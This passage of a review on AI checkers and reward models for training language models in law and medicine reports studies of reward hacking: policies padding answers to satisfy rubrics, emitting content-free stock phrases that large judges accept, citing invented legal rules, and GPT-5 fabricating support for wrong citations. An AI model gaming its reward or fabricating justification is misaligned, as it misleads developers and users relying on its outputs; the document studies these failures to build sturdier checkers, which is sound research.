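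Two other methods make this trick harder. Huang and colleagues shuffle the answer options and have the policy answer again from the same rationale, so a rationale that says "the answer is C" points to the wrong option. The policy earns the full bonus only if both answers agree and are correct. On one set of video questions, the share of answers that stayed consistent after shuffling rose from 49.8% with ordinary GRPO to 74.6% with their method. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on visual mathematics.

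In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) delete the answer from the rationale before a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, reads it. The verifier predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without. If the two predictions match, the rationale counts as sufficient. Yu and colleagues also measured how much the policy relied on its rationale by cutting the text short at various points and checking how much the probability of the final answer changed. Rewarding sufficiency generally increased this reliance too, which matters because an empty rationale hurts a policy's answers more when the policy relies on it.

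Accuracy, however, stayed about the same as with answer-only reward. Yu and colleagues explain that these rewards shape how a model uses and presents its reasoning but add no information about the task. Where the model could hardly solve a task already, the extra reward didn't reliably help. On eight tasks where the rationales had been nearly useless, it helped to first train the model on rationales from a stronger model, o3-mini. With enough of these examples, accuracy reached roughly 50–63%, compared with about 30% without them.

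More consistency doesn't always mean more accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared several rewards on video questions. The most consistent model, at 86.4%, scored 49.4% on the hardest questions, while their own method was 82.4% consistent and scored 53.4%. Ordinary GRPO had 57.9% consistency and scored 46.7%. Part of the improvement over GRPO didn't come from the consistency bonus, since removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model was enough to raise consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%.

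The answer key ties consistency to the truth. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without one, though in this case consistency means agreement among a model's own answers. Fan, Pu and colleagues studied a method that has a model answer each question many times and rewards the most common answer. On medical multiple-choice questions, the model agreed with itself more and more but became little more accurate. To find out why, they trained a model on the same mathematics problems in two formats. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose and then collapsed, because different mistakes kept leading to the same wrong option and training reinforced it.

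Fan and colleagues then replaced the agreement reward with scores from a medical process reward model, still without an answer key. Average accuracy across four medical benchmarks rose to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% under the agreement reward and 63.5% before training. The medical reward model has eight billion parameters, about as many as CLARITY's checker, but its developers built it to judge reasoning steps against clinical guidelines and medical literature.

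## Giving the checker the knowledge it lacks

A checker that can only test consistency will pass an invented article of law whenever the article supports the correct option. A mid-sized model can catch the invention only if it has the real law, which a developer can provide without enlarging the model. The developer can give the checker a reference answer, an expert's rubric or a retrieved source to use while judging, or train it beforehand on the field's typical errors.

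### A reference answer

The simplest way to give a checker the knowledge it lacks is to show it a correct answer, with its reasoning, alongside the response. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps on questions the checker can't answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a worked answer, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked every response as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a human.

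The study measures agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass half the responses, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
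|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Qwen2.5-7B graded little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer. With a human reference, it graded them about as well as the ones it could answer. GPT-4o is much larger but had the same weakness, and Krumdick and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-7B with references can grade better than GPT-4o without them. A judge's own attempt at a question therefore predicts where it will need help, much as the closed-book quiz does. But the improvement with references, as with the correct solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, doesn't prove that the judges lacked only knowledge.

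The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it if people verify it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had verified them, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately falsified human references. Skipping the verification is risky, because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

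The main requirement is expert time. Writing and checking each finance question and its answer took about an hour. At that rate, one expert would need about five years of full-time work to produce worked answers for the 10,178 medical questions used in *Med-RLVR*, though verifying a model's drafts should be quicker. The exam key can't replace worked answers because it contains only the correct letters, which a model can also reach through a plausible shortcut.

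A human grader with a good reference can grade reliably without much expertise. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers graded answers about Korean statutes using the official answers and the relevant documents. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88 and considered reliable grading feasible without specialist legal training. The language-model judge in the same study was stricter, rejecting 15% of the answers they accepted and accepting only 3% of those they rejected.

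Strictness is a problem when a question has several good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges given only references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a similar problem with news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its criticisms more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer.

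Legal reasoning falls between these cases, because lawyers can reach the same result by different arguments. The judges in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, receive a reference solution and instructions to credit departures from it only if they are legally sound. Applying this sensible rule takes the knowledge that the reference was meant to supply, so a false rule that the reference never mentions can pass as an alternative argument.

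*GPBam* also has its judges grade three control texts for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A developer could run the same controls on a checker before training. If the checker gives a respectable score to the answer that only repeats the facts, the policy can earn one too without doing any legal analysis.

A judge may also detect an omission but misjudge its importance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* includes the reasons three models gave for their marks on the Thai essay that never cited Section 1023/1. All three mentioned the missing citation, and one described the section as decisive. They still placed the essay in the band for correct answers with acceptable reasoning, far above the strictest examiner's mark.

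### An expert's rubric

A rubric sets in advance how much each point counts. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, and negative weights penalise faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A criterion must contain everything a grader needs to apply it, so the checker only has to decide whether the response matches a description, which is mostly reading comprehension.

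A rubric in this style for the question about the burnt equipment might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Concludes that A bears the loss and still owes the price | +10 |
| Explains that the equipment counted as delivered because A already had it | +8 |
| Explains that B's ownership does not leave B with the risk | +5 |
| Cites Article 147 as giving the seller a right to the price | −8 |

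Suppose the checker adds up the weights of the criteria that a rationale meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights, 23. A sound rationale that meets the first three criteria scores 100%. A shortcut that reaches the right conclusion through the invented version of Article 147 scores 2/23, or 9%. But if the policy attributes the same invented rule to Article 150, no penalty applies and the score rises to 43%. That is still well below the score of a sound rationale, but on a hard question the policy may not produce a sound rationale in a group of six, and the shortcut could then earn the highest reward.

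To see how well models apply such criteria, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same responses to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.589. Agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its family. On a second measure of agreement, the experts scored slightly higher than all the models. These models' sizes are not public, and none is an open model of about seven billion parameters, so a mid-sized checker might do worse.

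Agreement was lower in earlier work without expert criteria for each question. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that experts agreed with a model judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If each verdict was a choice between two equally likely options, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28. Some of the difference from *PRBench* must come from better models, and the earlier study used only 25 questions. It is also easier to decide whether a response mentions a given rule than whether its advice is good. But rubrics are meant to make the task easier, and experts do the harder part when they write them.

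Writing these rubrics takes considerable work. In *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. A typical legal task has 17 criteria, so about one per task remained in dispute. Rubrics of that length for 10,178 medical questions would contain about 173,000 criteria, nine times as many as *PRBench* has.

*FaithMed* (2026) reduces the work by applying one set of criteria to many medical questions. The criteria follow the stages of evidence-based medicine, from asking a clear clinical question to reviewing the final decision. A language model scores sample responses against draft criteria, and software calculates how often each criterion applies, how often responses meet it, and how much the criteria overlap. Another model merges or rewrites weak criteria, and a medical expert makes the final edits.

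Such general criteria contain few medical facts, so a checker can confirm that the policy retrieved evidence and discussed how it applied to the patient without noticing that the dose came from an outdated guideline. The expert edits far less text, but the checker again needs medical knowledge to catch a false claim.

Adding more judges does little to replace the missing expertise. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert rubrics. Of the verdicts that three language models gave on the same items, 55.8% repeated the error, compared with an expected 27.5% if their mistakes had been independent. Across the study's datasets, the median verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single judge. That comparison favours the single judge, since the researchers chose it using the same data,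 but a vote can't remove an error that most voters share.

### Retrieved sources

References and rubrics have to be written for each question, whereas statutes and clinical guidelines already exist. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) introduced an eight-billion-parameter process reward model that uses medical documents to judge reasoning. A search tool finds documents using the question and a rationale as its query, and the model receives the documents with the question and rationale. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the lowest probability becomes the score for the whole rationale. If three steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the rationale scores 0.2, whereas an average would give 0.68 and partly hide the bad step.

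One example from the Med-PRM paper shows how a document can expose a false claim. The question is about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. After four sound steps, the policy wrote that a posterior urethral valve, an obstruction in the fetus's urinary tract, could be the cause. This is a false medical claim comparable to the invented Article 147. According to a retrieved document, the obstruction leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM's scores dropped sharply at that step, while those of a conventional process reward model stayed fairly high.

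The effect on final answers was smaller than this example might suggest. An eight-billion-parameter policy correctly answered 68.8% of the questions in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.2%, so the checker added about 3 points to voting alone. Yun and colleagues also found that Med-PRM did better than a version trained without documents.

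Retrieval can also bring in the wrong text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, giving a judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors found by two to five points. The most relevant 11% of the right source was enough to preserve 98% of the detection rate. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false complaints by about 14%. In the burnt equipment example, a developer would therefore do better to supply only the cited articles of the Contract Law, in the edition that applied to the exam, than the whole law.

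A checker can miss a bad citation even when it has the text of the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered some real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. The easiest errors replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the hardest kept the case but changed the page number. Fourteen model configurations received the passage and the text of the cited page, then judged whether the page supported the claim. They caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

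In one example, the original citation supported the principle that a statement must be read in context. The altered citation led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and wrote that the page explicitly stated this principle. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 made up supporting text in this way. Verma attributes the misses to topical matching, in which a model accepts a page because it concerns the same dispute or doctrine.

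The models had the text they needed, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. Some apparent misses may be correct judgments, since legal analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84–88% of the time and a different page can support the same claim. Many of the altered citations included a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Ordinary software could flag such cases by searching the page for the quotation, and the model would then only need to judge paraphrases.

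### Learning from typical errors

Once a developer knows which mistakes a checker makes, the easiest response is to warn against them in its instructions. Verma did this after studying GPT-5's misses. The new prompt instructed models to look for quoted words on the page, to judge the specific page rather than the general topic, and to attribute a statement to the page only if it appeared there. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

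With this prompt, every configuration caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 points in court opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but also rejected more valid citations, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical in general, not more selective. The results are somewhat more encouraging than that, because the gap in acceptance rates between valid citations and wrong pages widened for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions and for 11 on briefs. GPT-5's gap on court opinions grew from 44 to 52 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling valid citations from wrong pages in both kinds of document.

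The extra false rejections could still harm training. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 11.6% of valid citations in court opinions under the original prompt and 16.9% under the new one. If such errors were independent, rejecting every rationale with a flagged citation would reject 39% of sound rationales with four citations under the original prompt and 52% under the new one. This would encourage the policy to cite less law.

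An option that takes more work is to train the checker on labelled errors. The usual automatic method has a model continue a rationale from each step several times, and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This works badly on hard questions, where continuations rarely reach the right answer even from a sound start. The method also favours shortcuts, because a false step gets a good label if the right answer tends to follow.

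For Med-PRM, a large model instead labelled each step after reading the retrieved documents. On 180 steps that experts had also labelled, its labels correlated with theirs at 0.74 for easy questions and 0.71 for hard ones. Labels from continuations reached 0.64 to 0.70 on easy questions but only 0.31 to 0.34 on hard ones. The 180 steps came from six questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The labelling model also saw the correct answer, so its agreement with the experts can't be attributed to the documents alone, and it may have rated bad steps too highly when they led to that answer.

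Yun and colleagues put the cost of the training data at less than $20, far below the cost of having experts label every step. The low cost depends on having a larger model do the labelling, so the small checker gets much of its expertise from that model. It also picks up the larger model's mistakes. If the larger model applies a false rule and the search doesn't find the real one, the checker will learn to accept the false rule.

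*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of training with the value of search. Its checker, Med-TIV, has seven or eight billion parameters and can write several search queries while it judges a rationale. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correctly deciding whether the whole rationale contains an error. Training uses only examples on which the checker's repeated attempts disagree, since the others provide no learning signal.

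A trained checker without search raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6% when it helped select answers from a seven-billion-parameter policy. Adding search raised accuracy only to 70.5%. With a stronger policy, search added 1.0 point. In another test, a simple majority vote brought the first policy to 66.4%, so the checker's training may account for only part of the rise. The small benefit from search suggests that the checker already knew many of the facts these exam questions require, or that the search often failed to find the missing ones. The checker searched PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, which may lack recent findings and regional guidelines.

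The labels limit which shortcuts the checker can learn to catch. Zhang and colleagues took them from Med-PRM's data and describe them as human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues report expert annotation for only the 180 steps. The labels may therefore record little more than whether the final answer was right. If so, a rationale that reached the right answer through a false rule would be labeled error-free, and training would reward the checker for passing it.

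Knowledge learned in training is also harder to update than a document. When China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021, a checker trained on errors in the old articles would have needed new labels and more training, but a checker that looked up each citation would have needed only the new text.

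## Using a larger checker: what it fixes and what it does not

A developer who has no statutes, rubrics or labelled errors to give a checker can replace it with a larger model. The larger model should misread fewer complicated rationales, lose track of long arguments less often and have more knowledge of the field. There is good evidence that larger models read better, up to a point. Knowledge also grows with size, but much more in some fields than in others, and some large models have a fault that smaller models in the same family mostly lack.

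### What scaling experiments predicted

Early work on checker size looked at reward models that predict which response people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised a policy against each one, with the six-billion-parameter model's score serving as the true reward.

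The true reward rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

true reward with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

true reward with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

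α describes the initial rise in reward, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers the reward. Both varied smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger models had a smaller β. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. Halving β doubles both numbers. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy improve for longer, but the true reward still falls eventually.

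These reward models learned from the same model that was later used to evaluate them, so their errors were failures to imitate it. A checker can also be wrong because it never learned the relevant legal rule, and the formulas don't separate that kind of error from other errors.

*WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models became steadily better at detecting deceptive features in a response as size and data increased. Judgments that depended on objective knowledge improved mainly in the larger models, while agreement with subjective preferences showed no trend. These results support using a large checker for plausible shortcuts, which are deceptive and often depend on a false fact. They also suggest that a developer who measures average agreement with human preferences could miss the benefit.

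### Reading a response against a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares checkers on a task where the rubric supplies most of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and each checker decided which criteria every answer met. The paper measured these decisions against the majority verdict of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

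| Checker | Medicine: agrees | Medicine: wrongly passes | Science: agrees | Science: wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

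The percentages are shares of all criteria, so they understate how often a checker passes a criterion it should reject. If the panel rejected 70% of the medical criteria, which would fit the untrained policy's low scores, Qwen3-30B-A3B would have wrongly passed 53% of those and GPT-OSS-20B about 7%.

Within each family, the smaller models agreed less with the panel, and in the GPT-5 family most of the extra errors were false acceptances. But a model's family mattered far more than its size. GPT-OSS-20B has a sixth of the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B and came within two points of it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B and did far worse. Both use only three to four billion parameters per token, so the number used per token doesn't explain the gap either. Differences in their training, or in how much they reasoned before answering, are more likely causes.

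A checker below some size can't do the job. The smallest Qwen2.5 models missed most contradictions in CLARITY's detection test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of training on code in which the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Above that minimum size, parameter count is a much weaker predictor of a checker's accuracy.

For long arguments, even a small improvement per step would matter. If a checker wrongly objected to 1% of sound steps instead of 3%, it would reject about 11% of sound twelve-step rationales instead of about 31%. The rubric test doesn't show whether larger checkers achieve this, because it doesn't vary the length of the argument or measure whether each step follows from the last.

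### Knowledge grows unevenly

Exam scores give a rough idea of how much more a larger model knows. Lin and colleagues report the scores of three untrained models on their validation questions.

| Model | Chinese judicial exam | US medical licensing exam |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 86.3% |

Increasing the checker's size from three to seven billion parameters within one model family added about as much in law as in medicine. Moving from the seven-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o added 37 points in medicine but only 11 in law. But the law and medicine comparison also mixes languages and countries. GPT-4o may have been trained on less text about Chinese law than about American medicine, and it might do much better on American law.

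The legal exam's format also lowers the scores, because a model earns a mark only if it judges all four options correctly. If a model judged each option independently and with the same accuracy, GPT-4o's 39.9% would correspond to about 80% accuracy per option, and the seven-billion-parameter model's 29.3% to about 74%. A checker judging separate claims would probably do better than its exam score suggests, but GPT-4o's estimated lead is only six points per option.

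Training on the exam can matter more than size. After answer-only training, the seven-billion-parameter policy scored well above GPT-4o in law (58.5%), though well below it in medicine. Judges grade poorly when they can't answer the question themselves, so as a legal checker GPT-4o would need the statute or a worked answer for many questions. It would need far less help in medicine.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's leading models are much stronger, so its scores don't show how much domain knowledge the best current checker has. But they were uneven across subjects, which is a reason to test a candidate checker on the relevant exam instead of inferring its legal knowledge from its medical or mathematical scores.

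### Training against a weak and a strong checker

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a more accurate checker makes a better reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. An automated process had written the rubrics. The panel of three graded the same responses but did not influence training.

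To measure how much of the policy's apparent progress was real, they defined the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the checker now credited but had not credited at the previous measurement. A new credit counted as incorrect only if all three panel members rejected it:

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

Suppose the checker newly credits two criteria on the question about the burnt equipment. One, with a weight of 10, requires the right conclusion. The other, with a weight of 8, requires an explanation of why the equipment counted as delivered. If the whole panel rejects the second credit because the response states that delivery had taken place without explaining why, the exploitation rate is 8/18, or 44%.

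With the weak checker, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate can rise because the policy gains more false credits at each measurement, or because real improvements become rarer and leave mostly errors among the new credits. Both may have happened here. By the panel's standard, the medical policy's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak checker's reward kept rising.

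Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of health questions with doctors' rubrics. The policy trained with the weak checker rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong checker reached 0.316 by the end. Training with the weak checker still raised the policy's HealthBench score overall, but the score would have been higher if training had stopped at step 200.

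These results are strong evidence for choosing a more accurate checker but weaker evidence for choosing a larger one, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in age and training as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B, which was almost as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B, did not serve as a checker during training. Each set-up also had only one training run.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. Medical experts had labelled criteria for a separate set of responses, and Mahmoud and colleagues scored each model against those labels using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the three panel members 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes, though requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely.

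Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36% of them, the checker credited a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response had not said. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

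All three causes are failures of careful reading, but the categories can't show how many errors came from missing knowledge. The model that described each error was told to ignore the subject matter and name only the structural failure. For example, if a checker confused two drugs because it didn't know the difference, its error would have been classified as accepting a related idea.

### What the rubric leaves out

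Even with the strong checker, training produced a policy that looked worse than the untrained one when judged without the rubric. The three panel models compared the two policies' responses to 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
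|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that required a response to include something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that required it to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

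This encourages padding. A policy that adds ten medical claims to a response may satisfy two more criteria. If one of the ten is false, the response may fail a criterion against incorrect statements. A single false claim is enough to fail that criterion, so each additional one adds no further penalty.

The 78.4% figure probably overstates the damage. The models judging without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This put long responses at a disadvantage even if their claims were just as reliable. As the policy satisfied more of the criteria for inclusion, its responses tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. On HealthBench questions, the same judges preferred the untrained policy only 57% of the time, excluding ties. No human experts made the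 comparison.

In a legal or medical rationale, though, the number of false claims matters as well as their proportion, because one invented rule can invalidate an argument no matter how many true statements surround it.

Using a stronger checker reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall medical quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak checker and by 0.95 points with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

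The rubric for the burnt equipment has a similar gap, since it penalises the invented rule only when the policy attributes it to Article 147. A large checker may recognise that Article 150 contains no such rule either, but this has no effect if it only matches the response to listed criteria. To use this ability, the developer has to add a general criterion with a substantial weight, such as a penalty for every rule that the checker classifies as false. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested adding penalties and changing the weights, but did not test either.

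### Large judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that some large models accept responses that contain no solution, a fault that smaller models in the same family mostly avoid. They were training a seven-billion-parameter policy, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each response against a reference answer, when the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the same stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

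The team then gave a range of judges ten such responses, each containing only a space, a punctuation mark, or a phrase that introduces reasoning without providing any. They paired these with questions from five collections, covering mathematics and general subjects, and every acceptance was an error. The table compares the Qwen2.5 family's results on this test with its performance on ordinary responses, including its agreement with human judges (kappa).

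| Parameters | Accuracy, standard test | Accuracy, hard test | Kappa with people | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.2% | 40.7% | 0.10 | Fewest |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 67.7% | 0.83 | Many |
| 3 billion | 88.4% | 75.2% | 0.82 | Many |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 80.2% | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| 14 billion | 92.4% | 78.4% | 0.88 | Few |
| 32 billion | 93.3% | 81.3% | 0.88 | More again |
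| 72 billion | 94.3% | 78.3% | 0.88 | 66.8% |

A developer who looked only at the standard test would choose the largest model, which was also the most likely to reward an empty answer. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but it was useless as a judge because its agreement with people was barely above chance.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model family. Llama 3 accepted 76.9% of empty responses at eight billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion, so the smaller model offered little protection. Among commercial models, GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1, a reasoning model, 6.0%.

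Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and, when their solution matches the reference, approve the response without properly reading it. They did not test this directly, but removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate for empty responses from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school problems. On one collection of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

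Another of their experiments fits the explanation even better. When the team asked the seven-billion-parameter model to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, its acceptance of empty responses to grade-school problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. On olympiad problems, which a model of that size can rarely solve, the rate barely changed, from 3.9% to 4.2%. It looks as though reasoning led the smaller model to solve the easy problems and approve its own work. Llama 3's result is harder to explain this way, because its 70-billion-parameter model accepted 89.1% of empty responses even on the olympiad problems.

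More reasoning can therefore make a checker worse, at least when it has a reference answer to match. The same could happen when a checker grades rationales. If a large legal checker works out for itself why Company A still owes the price, it may credit a rationale that never explains why, much as the judges in *LogicGraph* filled in a missing premise.

Retraining nearly removed the fault. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 responses that the 72-billion-parameter model had judged and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong. After training on the combined set, Qwen2.5-7B accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9% of the time for any one response in any collection. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and its accuracy on the standard test rose to 94.5%, matching the 72-billion-parameter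 model.

Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Another model of the same size, trained on those alone, accepted 1.1% of empty responses on average, but its worst rate was 11.5%. Adding the opening sentences mainly removed the remaining weak spots, which matters because a policy in training needs only one to exploit. As Gupta and Joshi point out, nobody has tested the retrained judge by training a policy against it. The judge also compares only final answers with a reference, so its success doesn't show that a small model can learn to recognise false law.

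### More large checkers add little independence

Large checkers tend to share mistakes, much as the rubric judges on HealthBench did. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried only about two effective votes. A standard formula shows how much correlation this implies. If *n* votes have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 provide two effective votes. Adding ninety more judges with the same correlation would raise that to only about 2.2. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

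Correlated errors also limit how well one large model can audit another. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of creative writing in which policies learned to exploit judges that lacked a reasoning stage, regardless of the judges' size. Judges that reasoned first seemed to do better, but the policies trained with them had learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger model used to measure the results. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may similarly share blind spots with the checkers it evaluates. Testing a legal checker against the statute's text is more independent than asking another model for its opinion, because the text doesn't depend on what any model learned.

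### Keeping ahead of a stronger policy

A checker that catches most of a policy's errors today may catch fewer as the policy improves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by keeping the raters the same and changing the model they judged. Seven models answered questions and justified their answers. The raters, three smaller commercial models, judged each answer first without the justification and later with it.

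The researchers divided the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. For each group, they measured how often raters judged the answers correctly after reading the justification. Their measure of verifiability is the average of the four rates, which is 0.5 for random judgments and 1 for perfect ones. False acceptance concerns only wrong answers, so the table shows the rates for those two groups. It covers six of the models on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark.

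| Model that wrote the answer | Its accuracy | Wrong answers caught if raters had rejected the bare answer | Wrong answers caught if raters had accepted the bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 84.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 65.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 27.5% | 5.2% |

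When raters had already recognised that an answer from Grok-4 was wrong, reading its justification changed their verdict about 80% of the time, compared with about 16% for OLMo2-7B. Raters reasoned briefly before judging the bare answer but not before judging the justified one, so the missing reasoning may account for some of the changed verdicts. It can't explain the difference between Grok-4 and OLMo2-7B, since the procedure was the same for both.

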